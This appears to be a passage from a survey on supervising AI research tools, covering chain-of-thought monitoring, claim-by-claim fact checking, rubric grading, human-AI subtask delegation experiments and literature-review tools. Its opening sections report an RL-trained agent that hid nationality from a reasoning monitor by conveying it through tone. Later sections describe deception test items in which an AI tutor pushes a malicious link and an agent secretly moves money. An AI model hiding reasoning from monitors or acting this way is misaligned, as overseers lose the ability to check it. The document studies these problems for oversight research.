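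The effects are not always so clear. During some of the training of recent OpenAI models, the models that assigned scores could read the chains of thought. OpenAI presented evidence that this did not make the reasoning harder to monitor, and Redwood Research mostly agreed with the analysis in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*. The effect may depend on how strongly the content of the reasoning influences the scores.

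Models can also hide information that training encourages them to mention. In one of the loan experiments, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed the monitor's reward, so it encouraged the agent to mention nationality. The agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning still kept nationality out of the text and conveyed it through tone. The researchers thought this was because the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before training. Keeping written reasoning out of the training signal is therefore a sensible precaution, but it does not guarantee faithful reasoning. Newer models can also do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which worries some safety researchers, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026).

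Separate contexts don't fully solve the problem either. The loan agent saw only the summary when it made its decision, but training had rewarded the two steps for their joint result, and the summary came to carry hidden information. The components of a research tool could start passing hidden information in a similar way if a developer tuned them together for users' ratings, which is the danger Stuhlmüller and Byun saw in end-to-end training.

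Developers could look for this by changing a detail that should not matter and running the step again. If a tool rates a trial's methods more highly after someone changes only the journal's name, the name affected the rating, even if the written reasoning doesn't mention it.

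## Checking a research answer claim by claim

A reader who has only a finished answer can't rerun the steps behind it, but can split the text into claims and compare each one with the sources. This works on any text, even if the system that wrote it kept no execution trace. It shows whether the claims match the evidence, but not how the system arrived at them.

### One summary, six claims

Most claim-checking systems follow roughly the same procedure:

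1. Split the text into claims that each make one point.
2. Reword each claim so that a reader can understand it alone.
3. Find evidence for it, in the cited paper or by searching.
4. Judge whether the evidence supports it.
5. Combine the verdicts into a score for the whole text.

Suppose a research tool writes this summary of an imaginary trial: "The trial randomly assigned 200 tired women without anemia to iron tablets or a placebo for 12 weeks. Fatigue scores in the iron group fell by 40%. They reported few side effects."

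| Claim, reworded to stand alone | Evidence in the paper | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The trial had 200 participants | 200 women took part | Supported |
| The participants were tired women without anemia | The entry criteria match | Supported |
| The trial randomly assigned them to iron tablets or a placebo | The methods section confirms this | Supported |
| Treatment lasted 12 weeks | Treatment lasted 8 weeks | Not supported |
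| Fatigue scores in the iron group fell by 40% | They fell by 40% with iron and 38% with the placebo | Supported |
| The women taking iron reported few side effects | Three women reported nausea | Supported |

The score is 5/6, or 83%, and would reach 100% if the tool corrected the length of the treatment. The fatigue claim would still mislead readers. Fatigue fell by nearly as much with the placebo, so the trial gives little reason to think iron helped. Most readers of the summary would conclude that iron helped, but the summary never states this, so it isn't on the list of claims to check. *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs* (2026) defines misleading content as factually correct content whose implied meaning is false or unsupported.

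The second step can also go wrong. In the last claim, "they" has to become "the women taking iron". If the checker instead writes "the women who took iron for 12 weeks", the wrong duration makes the whole claim false, and the verdict no longer shows where the error is. *Molecular Facts* (2024) therefore recommends claims that stand alone but contain as little extra information as possible.

### FActScore and SAFE

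*FActScore* (Min, Krishna et al., 2023) applied this procedure to biographies written by language models. A biography's score is the share of its claims that a chosen source supports, in this case Wikipedia. When people checked the claims, InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and the search-based PerplexityAI 71.5%. Splitting sentences into claims was useful because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information, which a single verdict on each sentence would have hidden.

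Because human checking cost $4 per biography, Min and colleagues also built automatic checkers. The best one for each model came within two percentage points of the human score. Matching an average score is easier than judging each claim correctly, since wrong approvals and wrong rejections can cancel out.

Using the score requires assuming that nobody would dispute whether the source supports a claim, that all claims matter equally, and that the source doesn't contradict itself. Min and colleagues chose biographies because they roughly meet these conditions, but medical research often meets none of them.

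SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), a 2024 system, uses Google instead of Wikipedia. *CREDENCE* (2026) describes SAFE as splitting a long answer into small facts, searching for each one and rating it separately.

Both systems are now mainly of historical interest. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) tested SAFE on 621 claims from AI-written research reports, and SAFE classified 55.9% of them correctly. By the paper's figures, about 59% of the claims were supported, so approving every claim would have been slightly more accurate. SAFE classified only 41% of the supported claims as supported. It looks for evidence in short search excerpts, while the evidence for a research claim is often spread across a paper.

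Huang and colleagues built a checker that reads the whole report for context, searches broadly and then asks detailed questions about each document it finds. It leaves sentences whole, partly to avoid splitting errors. With the same underlying model, GPT-4.1, it judged 83.4% of the claims correctly, for $1.16 per claim. But the two systems differ in too many ways for this comparison to show whether leaving sentences whole helped.

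### Factored Verification

George and Stuhlmüller (2023), in *Factored Verification*, brought claim checking to Elicit's own task of summarizing academic papers. They counted a claim as a hallucination if the supplied sources did not back it, even if it was true. A model split the summary into claims and estimated the probability that each one was correct. They then multiplied these probabilities:

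P(summary correct) = P(claim 1) × P(claim 2) × … × P(claim n)

and compared the product with a cutoff. As in any long chain of steps, the product falls with each extra claim, so a long, careful summary can look worse than a short, careless one. A related rule, which accepts a text only if every claim passes, slightly lowered performance in *DecMetrics* (2025), probably because claims that are hard to verify but inessential can sink the whole text.

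George and Stuhlmüller first tested their method on 4,000 items from HaluEval, a benchmark that pairs a faithful summary of a document with one that contains a subtle hallucination. With GPT-4, the method was right 76.2% of the time, compared with 75.5% for a chain of thought, a difference small enough to be chance. Isolating the checks helped ChatGPT, the weaker model, more. It was right 71.2% of the time when it checked the claims in separate calls and 63.3% when it listed and checked them all in a single response.

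They then took 200 questions that people had asked Elicit and had models summarize eight abstracts for each. To save money, they treated each sentence as one claim and checked only sentences with citations, against the cited abstracts. In about 100 claims that they inspected themselves, they agreed with every GPT-4 verdict of "supported" but with only 66% of its "unsupported" verdicts. They therefore multiplied the reported number of hallucinations by two thirds:

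| Model | Estimated hallucinations per summary | After correction | Summaries with a reported hallucination | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.62 | 0.49 | 54% | 42% |
| GPT-4 | 0.84 | 0.46 | 63% | 40% |
| Claude 2 | 1.55 | 0.95 | 83% | 72% |
| Claude Instant | 1.57 | 1.24 | 87% | 82% |

A model then revised the summary using the critiques of all the unsupported sentences. When GPT-4 instead looked for false claims in its summary as a whole and then revised it, the number of detected hallucinations rose by 37%. Checking sentences separately therefore seems to have made the critiques more useful. But the same kind of automatic check both guided the revisions and measured the improvement, so some revisions may have passed the check without making the summary more accurate.

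Many of the errors were hard to see. One study had investigated whether certain family doctors could secure shorter waiting times for their patients. Its abstract didn't give the answer, but the summary reported that they could. Other claims slightly exaggerated a finding or implied a link between two independent findings. George and Stuhlmüller thought they would have missed many of these errors without GPT-4's critiques. When they gave such work to contractors without specialist knowledge, the contractors agreed with one another on only 38% of unsupported claims.

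### The same text can get different scores

A score that counts claims depends on how the checker splits the text into claims. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (Wanner, Ebner and colleagues, 2024) uses the deliberately false example "Charles Babbage was a French mathematician, philosopher, and food critic." Babbage was an English mathematician and philosopher. If a checker splits the sentence into four claims, one for his nationality and one for each occupation, two are true and the score is 50%. If it splits the sentence into "a French mathematician" and "a philosopher and food critic", both claims are false and the score is 0%.

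The researchers then ran several splitting methods on the same biographies. The methods averaged between 20.0 and 42.3 valid claims per biography, and the biographies' FActScores changed with the method. This makes scores from different studies hard to compare, even when the studies use the same metric. People don't provide a fixed standard either. In *Factcheck-Bench* (2023), human annotators and ChatGPT divided 66 of 277 sentences into different numbers of claims.

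A claim can be too large to check reliably, as well as too small. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) reports that a model checking a statement with several parts sometimes approved the whole statement after finding evidence for only some of them.

### When splitting improves the verdict

*Decomposition Dilemmas* (Hu, Long and Wang, 2024) tested three splitting methods with checkers of different strengths. The table gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of a checker's accuracy on supported texts and its accuracy on unsupported texts, so guessing scores 50%.

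| Checker | Text | No splitting | Best splitting method | FActScore's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore | Single claims from Wikipedia | 54.8% | 56.9% | 56.9% |
| MiniCheck | Single claims from Wikipedia | 80.0% | 76.8% | 71.1% |
| MiniCheck | ChatGPT answers | 56.8% | 59.0% | 56.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | ChatGPT answers | 65.3% | 67.3% | 57.9% |

When the input was a single claim, splitting it slightly improved the accuracy of AlignScore, the weakest checker, but every splitting method lowered the accuracy of the stronger MiniCheck. On longer answers, the best method helped slightly, but FActScore's method, which produces the most claims, made GPT-4o-mini considerably less accurate.

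Hu and colleagues explain this as a trade-off. If A is the checker's accuracy, e the error from searching for evidence once, and E the total error from splitting and repeated searching, then

gain = A(small claims) × (1 − E) − A(whole text) × (1 − e)

Suppose e is 5% and E is 15%. A weak checker that is right 60% of the time on whole texts and 80% on small claims gains 11 percentage points from splitting the text. A strong checker that improves only from 85% to 90% loses about four points. As checkers get better at judging whole texts, splitting has less room to help.

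Longer texts can benefit more from being split into claims. In one experiment, GPT-4o divided texts of one to nine sentences into a set number of claims. For nine-sentence texts, F1, a measure that combines precision and recall, rose from 0.62 without splitting to 0.73 with six claims, then fell back to 0.62 with nine. For single sentences, F1 fell from 0.94 to 0.85 as the number of claims rose from one to nine.

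Some of the loss came from errors in the splits. The splitting models dropped causes and contrasts, left pronouns unclear, repeated simple facts or changed the meaning. When Hu and colleagues had a model look for these errors and redo the split, accuracy with FActScore's method on ChatGPT answers rose from 57.9% to 67.0%, only slightly better than the 65.3% without splitting.

*MiniCheck* (2024) also found that splitting claims made almost no difference with GPT-4, at two to four times the cost. However, *QuanTemp* (2024) found that splitting helped with claims about numbers, especially when the evidence conflicted, because it led to better searches for claims that were only partly correct.

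Whether splitting a claim into subclaims helps may depend mainly on the evidence supplied with each subclaim. In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026) studied news rumors from Twitter, for which people had picked out the passages relevant to each subclaim. Without splitting, a model judged the rumors with an F1 of 0.564. When the model was given correct verdicts on the subclaims, F1 was 0.587 if each subclaim came with all the evidence and 0.627 if each came with its own passages. On a larger set of claims from many fields, splitting without matched evidence or verdicts lowered F1 from 0.755 to 0.688.

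Matched evidence alone was not enough. Without the verdicts on the subclaims, F1 fell to 0.549, below the result without splitting. When a model supplied the verdicts, F1 was 0.596 with matched evidence and 0.434 with all the evidence repeated. A literature-review tool would have to find the matching passages itself, so its gain would probably be smaller than in this experiment. Akhter and colleagues also recommend that checkers leave doubtful subclaims undecided, but their support for this is modest. A cautious checker that left 35% of subclaims undecided was much less accurate on the subclaims than one that left 16% undecided, but led to nearly the same final scores.

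### True claims that add up to a false impression

Judging every claim in the iron summary correctly would still have missed its problem. Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025) tested this weakness in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*. They took summaries of books and television episodes and rearranged the events to suggest false causes, without changing any event. In one story, Mike is violent, and Amy then leaves him and goes out with John. In the false version, Amy goes out with John first, which seems to provoke Mike's violence.

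They measured how often an evaluator would rank an accurate summary above a misleading one, where guessing would score 50%. FActScore reached 50.5%. The same model, GPT-4o-mini, reached 64.2% when it judged each text as a whole, so splitting the text into claims removed most of the information it needed. The researchers improved on claim-by-claim methods by also checking the order of events. A research summary would need other checks, such as whether a reported improvement is relative to a control group.

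Omissions are also hard to detect from a list of claims. Min and colleagues give the example of a biography of Mary I of England that is accurate but never explains how she returned to the line of succession and became queen. SAFE's measure of completeness sets a number of supported facts that counts as a full answer, but an answer can reach that number with unimportant facts.

The errors that matter most may barely affect the score. Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025), in *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, had a model remove or falsify the most important fact in answers to 6,733 questions. FActScore stayed about the same when the fact was missing and fell by only about 5–7% when it was wrong. An answer can wrongly state that the solar system has nine planets and still score well if it describes each planet correctly. The researchers proposed labeling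 some claims as vital and flagging any answer that omits one or gets it wrong. For a contested research question, deciding which claims are vital may require much of the judgment the check was supposed to replace.

Caveats are often essential in research. *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026) found that a text can keep many of the original facts and still mislead if it loses the conditions or counterevidence. The survey *Formal Methods for Fact-Checking and Information Integrity* (2026) adds that splitting a text into claims can preserve its truth but change what a reader would infer from it.

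### Grading whole reports with lists of criteria

Many benchmarks from 2025 and 2026 grade long research reports with rubrics, lists of separate criteria that a model applies to each report. A rubric can include criteria for what the report should contain, so it can reveal some omissions that claim checking can't.

*DEER* (2025) evaluates reports on 7 dimensions, divided into 25 subdimensions. For report quality, it has 101 items, some about whether the report covers a point and others about how well it does so. It measures factual accuracy separately.

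Another benchmark, ResearchRubrics, gives each criterion a weight, which is negative for faults. According to *Dr.Credit* (2026), a model gives a yes-or-no verdict on each criterion, and the score is

total weight of the criteria met / total of the positive weights

Suppose a rubric for a report on iron supplements gives 5 points for covering trials in people without anemia, 3 for discussing side effects and 2 for comparing doses. It subtracts 4 for attributing an improvement to iron without a placebo comparison. A report that covers the trials and side effects but makes this mistake scores (5 + 3 − 4)/10, or 40%. If the rubric's author had not thought to penalize this mistake, the same report would score 80%.

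Rubrics can also miss plain factual errors. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) replaced three to five facts in each of 750 reports with plausible false ones and compared the scores of the two versions. Rubrics that a model wrote from the question alone failed to rank the accurate report higher in 13.2% of cases. Criteria tied to specific evidence reduced the failure rate to 6.1%.

Agreement among reviewers about what a rubric should contain doesn't show that a model applying it would give the grades an expert would. In *CompareDR* (2026), three reviewers were unanimous in 93.0% of their decisions to keep, revise or remove a criterion. To test the model's grading as well, the researchers had people compare pairs of anonymous reports without seeing the model's judgments.

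A rubric score is also weak evidence of whether the argument is valid. *RubricAtlas* (2026) takes its criteria from the kinds of analysis that recur in expert reports, so it measures which analyses a report includes. It leaves the argument's validity out of the combined score because its general rules for judging validity needed more testing. *ReportLogic* (2026) assesses logical quality directly by giving the judge specific passages to inspect and examples of good and bad reasoning for each dimension.

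### From a real citation to a sound conclusion

People often speak of "checking the citations" as one task, but it can involve three very different questions:

| Question | How to answer it | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Does the cited source exist? | Open the link or look up the paper | The tool invented the iron trial |
| Does the source support the sentence? | Compare the sentence with the relevant passage | Fatigue fell by 14% in the paper, not 40% |
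| Does the conclusion follow from the evidence? | Compare it with all the relevant findings, including any the report left out | Fatigue fell by 40% with iron, but by 38% with the placebo |

Software can check whether a link works almost unaided, but a working link is little evidence that the page supports the claim. In the 2026 tests by Onweller and colleagues, nearly all the links worked, but many of the pages did not support the stated facts. In 2023, Min and colleagues found that 36.0% of PerplexityAI's supported sentences had citations, compared with 37.6% of its unsupported ones, so the presence of a citation did not help a reader judge whether a sentence was accurate.

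A sentence that matches its source can still be part of a bad argument. Huang and colleagues point out that the source may be outdated, disputed or chosen because it agrees with the report. Citation checks also skip uncited sentences, which often combine findings from several papers and may contain the main conclusion. The researchers used a pilot study of real reports to identify errors at three stages: collecting sources, analyzing them and generalizing from them. Checking that a source exists catches only some collection errors. It may take someone who knows the wider literature to notice a generalization error, such as applying a result from anemic patients to everyone.

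Even specialists find it difficult to check claims in research reports. Huang and colleagues asked PhD-level researchers to check reports on topics in which they had published, and hid claims with known answers among the real ones. At least four fifths of the hidden claims contained planted errors. Without AI verdicts, the experts judged only 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly, so expert labels are an unreliable standard for measuring automatic checkers.

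The experts then reviewed verdicts and evidence from three increasingly capable AI checkers, and the experts' accuracy rose to 90.9%. They reconsidered a claim only when the AI disagreed with the current verdict, so any error they shared with the AI would have remained.

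## Experiments in which people and models share subtasks

Splitting a task helps people supervise a model only if the people working on the parts catch the model's mistakes. In Ought's experiments without models, people often lacked the context to judge a single step. A model can supply more of that context, but it also supplies its own answers, which people may accept without much thought.

### Sandwiching

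In 2022, Samuel Bowman and colleagues at Anthropic ran an early test of people supervising a model with the model's own help. They used a design called sandwiching, in which the model is more capable than non-experts but less capable than experts. Non-experts answer questions with the model's help, and researchers use the experts' answers only to score the results. Bowman's participants chatted with an unreliable model about exam questions and about stories they had too little time to read. They did better than both the model alone and people without help. But they could discuss the questions with the model however they liked, so the experiment doesn't show whether splitting the questions into parts helped.

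### Passing uncertain subtasks to people

A model can also split a question itself, do the parts it is sure of and pass the rest to a person. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested this kind of delegation with GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, and online workers who were not experts in the subjects. It worked as follows:

1. GPT-5-mini splits the question into subtasks, about nine on average. It answers each one and reports its confidence from 0 to 1.
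2. A person answers every subtask for which the model's confidence is below 0.8, and may also change the other answers.
3. GPT-5-mini combines all the answers into a final one.

The researchers tried delegation on 191 questions from eight datasets, choosing those on which GPT-5-mini was least confident. They used 69 of these to tune rules for choosing between human and model answers, and reported results for the other 122. Delegation got 29.5% of the 122 right by majority vote, compared with 35.2% for people working alone and 37.7% for the model alone. The table gives the number of correct answers for each kind of question:

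| Kind of question | Questions | People alone | Model alone | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts that require a search | 20 | 9 | 6 | 11 |
| Long texts | 16 | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| Reasoning puzzles | 46 | 13 | 12 | 12 |
| Graduate-level science | 12 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Very hard specialist questions | 11 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Detecting deception | 17 | 9 | 14 | 0 |
| All | 122 | 43 | 46 | 36 |

On long texts, delegation scored 25 percentage points higher than people alone, or four more correct answers. But people received only 0.5% of the subtasks for these questions, and the model got no more questions right when it split them into subtasks than when it didn't. The gain is therefore not evidence that subtasks help people catch a model's mistakes.

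The factual questions are better evidence, because people received almost half of the subtasks and delegation did better than either people or the model alone. Many of these questions required several linked facts, each of which a person could look up separately. Still, delegation produced only two more correct answers than people alone, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Delegation did badly on the science questions. For some of them, GPT-5-mini answered every subtask with a confidence of at least 0.9, passed none to a person and still reached the wrong answer. The comparison is also biased in favor of people working alone, because the interface always listed the correct answer first and people chose the first option more often on these questions than on others (38% versus 21% of the time).

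Without the deception questions, delegation would have got 36 of 105 right, compared with 34 for people and 32 for the model. These differences are too small to show that delegation helped, but its poor overall score came mainly from the deception questions.

### A split that left out the question

In the deception tasks, participants read a conversation and decided whether the AI assistant in it was behaving suspiciously. The paper's introduction reports that delegation brought no gain on these tasks, but the detailed results show that all 17 final answers were wrong. Guessing "yes" or "no" would have got about half of them right. A score of zero suggests that many of the answers did not address the question.

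Xu and colleagues read the subtasks and found the cause. The subtasks covered the topic of each conversation but not whether the AI was deceiving anyone. In one conversation, an AI tutor was secretly trying to get a user to click a malicious link, and GPT-5-mini split this into ten subtasks about gardening, such as how to remove weeds and keep cats away. In another, an agent secretly moved money to an unauthorized account, and the 14 subtasks were about spreadsheet columns and payment checks.

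Nobody who answered these subtasks could have corrected the mistake, because none of the subtasks was about deception. A literature-review tool could fail in the same way. If someone asks whether a set of trials gives a misleading picture of a drug, the tool might extract each trial's dose, length and result without checking whether the companies left unfavorable trials unpublished.

Passing on only low-confidence subtasks made this harder to notice, because people did not see the errors the model made with high confidence. In the conversations about agents such as the one that moved money, people received 2.3% of the subtasks. On deception questions, GPT-5-mini's confidence was also no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

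The same weakness appeared when the researchers used confidence to choose between complete answers from people and from the model. On 85 of the 952 questions, people were right and the model was wrong. The best rule passed only 9 of these to people and raised overall accuracy from 68.9% to 69.3%.

### More right answers, fewer corrections

In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) revised the method and tested it on a much larger scale. They collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on 3,957 questions, including questions about facts, deception and whether a household robot should carry out an instruction. At least three people answered each question under each condition, and they used the most common answer.

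In their version, called iterative subtask delegation, the model first stated the overall aim and explained how each subtask served it. This was meant to prevent the earlier failure on deception. The model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, answered each subtask several times and used the share of matching answers as its confidence. Its high-confidence answers appeared as suggestions that people could edit, and people answered the remaining subtasks themselves. The model then split any unresolved subtasks again or combined the answers into a final response for the person to review.

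The complete failure on deception did not recur. On transcripts of AI agents that might be sabotaging their tasks, people were right 71.7% of the time with this help and about 61% without it. Gemini alone also scored 71.7%. On a second set of deception questions, people scored 48.0% with help and 46.9% without. Stating the aim may have prevented another complete failure, but so may letting people review the final answer, which was also new.

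Across all the questions, accuracy was 62.5% without help and 64.5% with iterative delegation. But on questions that Gemini got wrong when it worked alone, people's accuracy was 36.2% without help and only 21.8% with it. Approximate counts, calculated from the published percentages, show how both results can hold:

| Gemini's own answer | Questions | People right without help | People right with delegation | Difference |
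|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 2,509 | 1,949 | 2,236 | +287 |
| Wrong | 1,448 | 524 | 316 | −208 |
| All | 3,957 | 2,473 | 2,552 | +79 |

With delegation, people gave 287 more correct answers where Gemini was right and 208 fewer where it was wrong, so overall accuracy rose. But people lost about 40% of the 524 correct answers in the second row, which are the ones that could have corrected the model.

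This matters most if a later step combines human and model answers. A perfect judge, who always picked the right answer when either Gemini or the people had it, would be right on 76.6% of the questions if the people worked without help. The judge would be right on only 71.4% if the people worked with delegation, even though those people were more accurate on average.

Overall accuracy can hide this loss even more when the model is good. Accuracy rose by about 11.5 points where Gemini was right and fell by 14.4 where it was wrong. If those two changes stayed the same, delegation would raise overall accuracy whenever the model was right more than about 56% of the time:

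14.4 / (11.5 + 14.4) ≈ 0.56

With a model that was right 95% of the time, people's overall accuracy would rise by about ten points, but they would become much worse at catching its remaining errors. A study of supervision therefore needs to report results separately for questions the model gets wrong.

The comparisons do not estimate the effect of delegation, because the researchers collected each condition in a separate study and their records do not show that they assigned people at random. The groups also differed in size. On the robot questions, for example, 11 people worked without help and 43 used delegation. Gemini could search the web when it answered some of the factual questions alone, but not when it helped people, so the mistakes the researchers counted were not always the ones it made as an assistant. The pattern is large enough to take seriously, but differences between the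 groups could explain part of it.

Data processing could also have distorted the results. On one set of cultural questions, the software at first discarded 25.8% of the answers from people working alone because of how the answers were formatted, but only 0.08% of those from people using delegation. Until the researchers fixed the problem, this difference accounted for most of delegation's apparent advantage on that set.

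### How pre-filled steps steer people

On those cultural questions, which made up almost a third of the total, the model answered 96% of the subtasks. In 86.5% of sessions, it left no subtask for the person to answer. People were therefore mostly reviewing the model's work, although the method was supposed to give them the parts the model could not do.

Shi and colleagues examined some of the questions on which people did worse with help. One asked people to choose the better of two replies to a writer who worried about the effect of streaming on the art. All three people working alone chose the reply that the original user had preferred. With delegation, the model had already filled in that the other reply was more empathetic and better overall, and all three people chose that one. They spent between 57 and 347 seconds on the question, compared with 27 to 80 seconds for those working alone.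 The model's answers to the subtasks looked like separate reasons but repeated one preference. Because the reference answer was a matter of taste, this example shows more clearly that the model influenced people than that it led them into error.

Pre-filled steps can also mislead people when the model answers correctly alone. One question was to identify a Danish film director whose birth year was a certain number of years after those of a singer and a film producer. Gemini alone answered correctly, but the three people using delegation each started from a different pre-filled name or date and arrived at a different wrong director. One person saw the correct name early on, as a low-confidence possibility, and later rejected it.

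Over-reliance, which means accepting a model's output when it is wrong, also occurs when tasks are not split. Shi and colleagues gave other people three possible answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6, each with a short reason. They shuffled the answers and hid the model's confidence to make its first choice less influential. On questions that Sonnet got wrong, people's accuracy was 20.6% with these suggestions and 36.7% without them. Even when one of the other suggestions was correct, people who picked from the list chose it only 11% of the time on one set of deception questions and 16% of the time when comparing replies.

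Xu and colleagues found a milder version of this effect when they showed people GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points on questions the model got right, but only by 5.3 on those it got wrong, a difference that could be chance. When the model was wrong, people adopted one of its suggestions 61% of the time. Because people missed corrections even when they saw the whole question, seeing the model's answers is a more likely cause of the missed corrections than splitting the question into subtasks.

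### Separating the split from the answer

Testing this would require four conditions:

| | Model's answers hidden | Model's answers visible |
|---|---|---|
| **Whole question** | People work alone | People see suggested answers |
| **Question split into subtasks** | People answer every subtask themselves | People review pre-filled subtasks |

Comparing the two rows when the model's answers are hidden would show the effect of splitting the question. Comparing the two columns when the question is left whole would show the effect of seeing the answers. The fourth condition, in which the question is split and the answers are visible, would show whether splitting strengthens or weakens the effect of seeing them.

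Shi and colleagues did not test subtasks with hidden answers. They also used Sonnet for the suggested answers and Gemini for the subtasks, so differences between those two conditions could come from the models. Xu and colleagues may have tested hidden answers, but their paper contradicts itself. It describes an interface that displayed the model's proposed answers, then explains the results by saying that people did not see those answers. Their model also wrote the final answer, so a wrong result does not show that the person missed an error.

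A clearer experiment would assign people to the four conditions at random, use one model throughout and let the person give the final answer each time. The researchers would generate the model's answers in advance, so that whenever they count the model as wrong, people actually saw that wrong answer. They would also need many questions that the model gets wrong. If they took 1,000 ordinary questions and the model was right on 90%, only 100 would test whether people catch its mistakes.

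Researchers could learn more from each question by varying the subtasks within it. A program could randomly leave some subtasks blank, fill some in correctly and fill others in with a known error. If people answer a blank subtask correctly 70% of the time but correct a planted error in the same subtask only 40% of the time, seeing the wrong answer has lowered their accuracy by 30 percentage points. This would measure over-reliance on individual steps, but not whether the question was divided well. To test the division, researchers could give one group subtasks written by a person who understands the question and another group subtasks written by the model.

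### Making people think before they accept an answer

Some interfaces try to help people while protecting their own judgment. They could have people record an answer before seeing the model's. Shi and colleagues suggest testing this, based on a 2021 study in which Zana Buçinca and colleagues found that designs that forced people to think reduced over-reliance. They also point to a fact-checking study by Rishub Jain and colleagues, in which people relied on a model more appropriately when they saw its search results and evidence but not its verdict. In a literature review, a tool could show the passage about blinding and ask the reader to judge it before revealing the model's rating.

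Another option is to make the model's reasoning easier to explore. *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025) turned written solutions to math problems into interactive displays, including one that drew the reasoning as a graph. In a study with 125 people, the displays significantly improved performance, and participants preferred the graph. The benefit may be smaller for research, because a summary of a trial may leave out a fact needed to check it, while a math solution contains most of what a reader needs.

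People can also break a task down themselves. *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 297 people to write a professional brief with either an ordinary AI chat tool or a version that first prompted them to set goals and break down the task. The prompted group wrote somewhat better briefs, by about 0.29 standard deviations, but took 28 minutes instead of 16. Both groups then wrote a second brief with the ordinary tool. The group that had been prompted earlier still did better, by 0.21 standard deviations, and took no longer.

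That group also found the AI less helpful and the work more demanding, even though their briefs were better. A company that chooses designs by user satisfaction might therefore drop a useful one. But Kewenig and colleagues measured writing quality, scored mainly by a model, and did not test whether people caught the AI's mistakes. Extra time also does not guarantee better checking. In the experiments by Shi and colleagues, people often took much longer with help without becoming more accurate.

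### When checking skills wear away

All these experiments measured people over a short period, so they could not show whether people who review a model's work every day slowly lose the skill to do it well. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that supervising AI does wear away the abilities it requires, in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a position paper that draws on earlier research and includes no new experiment. People who rarely do a task themselves get less practice at weighing evidence and noticing anything unusual, and repeated requests for approval make them pay less attention. If developers then train a model on these approvals, it may learn to produce work that tired reviewers accept.

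*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) describes the most direct evidence, a study of colonoscopies at several hospitals that had introduced AI to help doctors find adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. Doctors working without the AI found an adenoma in 28.4% of procedures before its introduction and 22.4% afterward. The study was observational, so differences in patients or in doctors' effort could explain some of the fall.

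Gan and Gan also used a mathematical model to show why a better automatic checker can leave an organization less prepared for the checker's failure. In their example, an organization with a weak checker detects 86.8% of errors while the checker works and 75.0% when it first fails, because staff have kept practicing. An organization with a strong checker detects 99.3% while the checker works but only 21.5% when it first fails, because the organization no longer pays for routine practice. These numbers depend on the example's assumptions and do not describe any real organization.

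A team that reviews research could practice by regularly judging some trials without seeing a model's ratings. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this kind of unaided work, along with planting known errors to see whether reviewers catch them. They also suggest watching for reviews that get faster while the approval rate stays the same. Such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and reviewers who know that managers count their disagreements with the model may start objecting to sound work.

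## Literature-review tools in use

Researchers settled on the stages of a systematic review long before language models could help with them. Most review tools follow the same four stages, so researchers can test each stage against reviews people have already finished.

### What a user of Elicit can open and correct

Elicit's Systematic Review workflow keeps the four stages separate and leaves a record of each. In 2026 Elicit redesigned the workflow around PRISMA 2020, a standard for reporting how a review team did its work.

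| Stage | What Elicit does | What the user can open | What the user can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Runs keyword searches and semantic searches, which match meaning instead of exact words | The searches and the papers they returned | The queries and the databases |
| Screening | Judges each paper against the inclusion criteria | The reason for each exclusion, with quotes from the paper | The criteria and any verdict |
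| Extraction | Fills a table with answers to the user's questions about each paper | The quote, table or figure behind each answer | The question for each column |
| Synthesis | Writes a report on up to 200 papers | The source cited for each sentence | Which papers and what information the report covers |

The screening record is the most useful record for finding mistakes because it includes the papers the tool rejected. A reviewer can read the reason for an exclusion and restore the paper. The search record can't list the papers the search missed. Elicit acknowledges that semantic search is less transparent and reproducible than keyword search, so its workflow now offers both.

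Following PRISMA means that a review documents its steps. The search may still have missed important studies, and the verdicts may still be wrong.

Laser AI, a competing tool, has a similar structure. In *Automation of Literature Reviews*, Nowak (2026) lists its main stages as setting up the criteria and forms, screening, extraction with links to the source, and a final check with an audit trail, but does not list search. Nowak is the chief technology officer of the company that makes Laser AI.

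Two open-source systems answer questions from the research literature by dividing the work into steps. PaperQA2, from the non-profit lab FutureHouse, gives an agent separate tools for finding papers, following citations, gathering evidence and writing an answer. In the evidence step, a model reads each retrieved passage separately, summarizes what it contributes to the question and scores its relevance. OpenScholar, from the University of Washington and the research institute Ai2, retrieves passages from open-access papers and drafts an answer. It then critiques the draft, searches again where evidence is missing and revises.

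Because the code for these systems is public, developers can log every call and rerun a single stage. But neither system produces a decision on every paper using fixed criteria, so users can't check a list of excluded papers as they could in Elicit's review workflow.

### Whether an agent's steps stay visible

Elicit introduced automated reports in 2025, promising that users could understand and edit every intermediate step. The reports followed the same stages as a systematic review. Elicit later added agents because that process didn't suit some questions, such as how products compare across regulatory filings.

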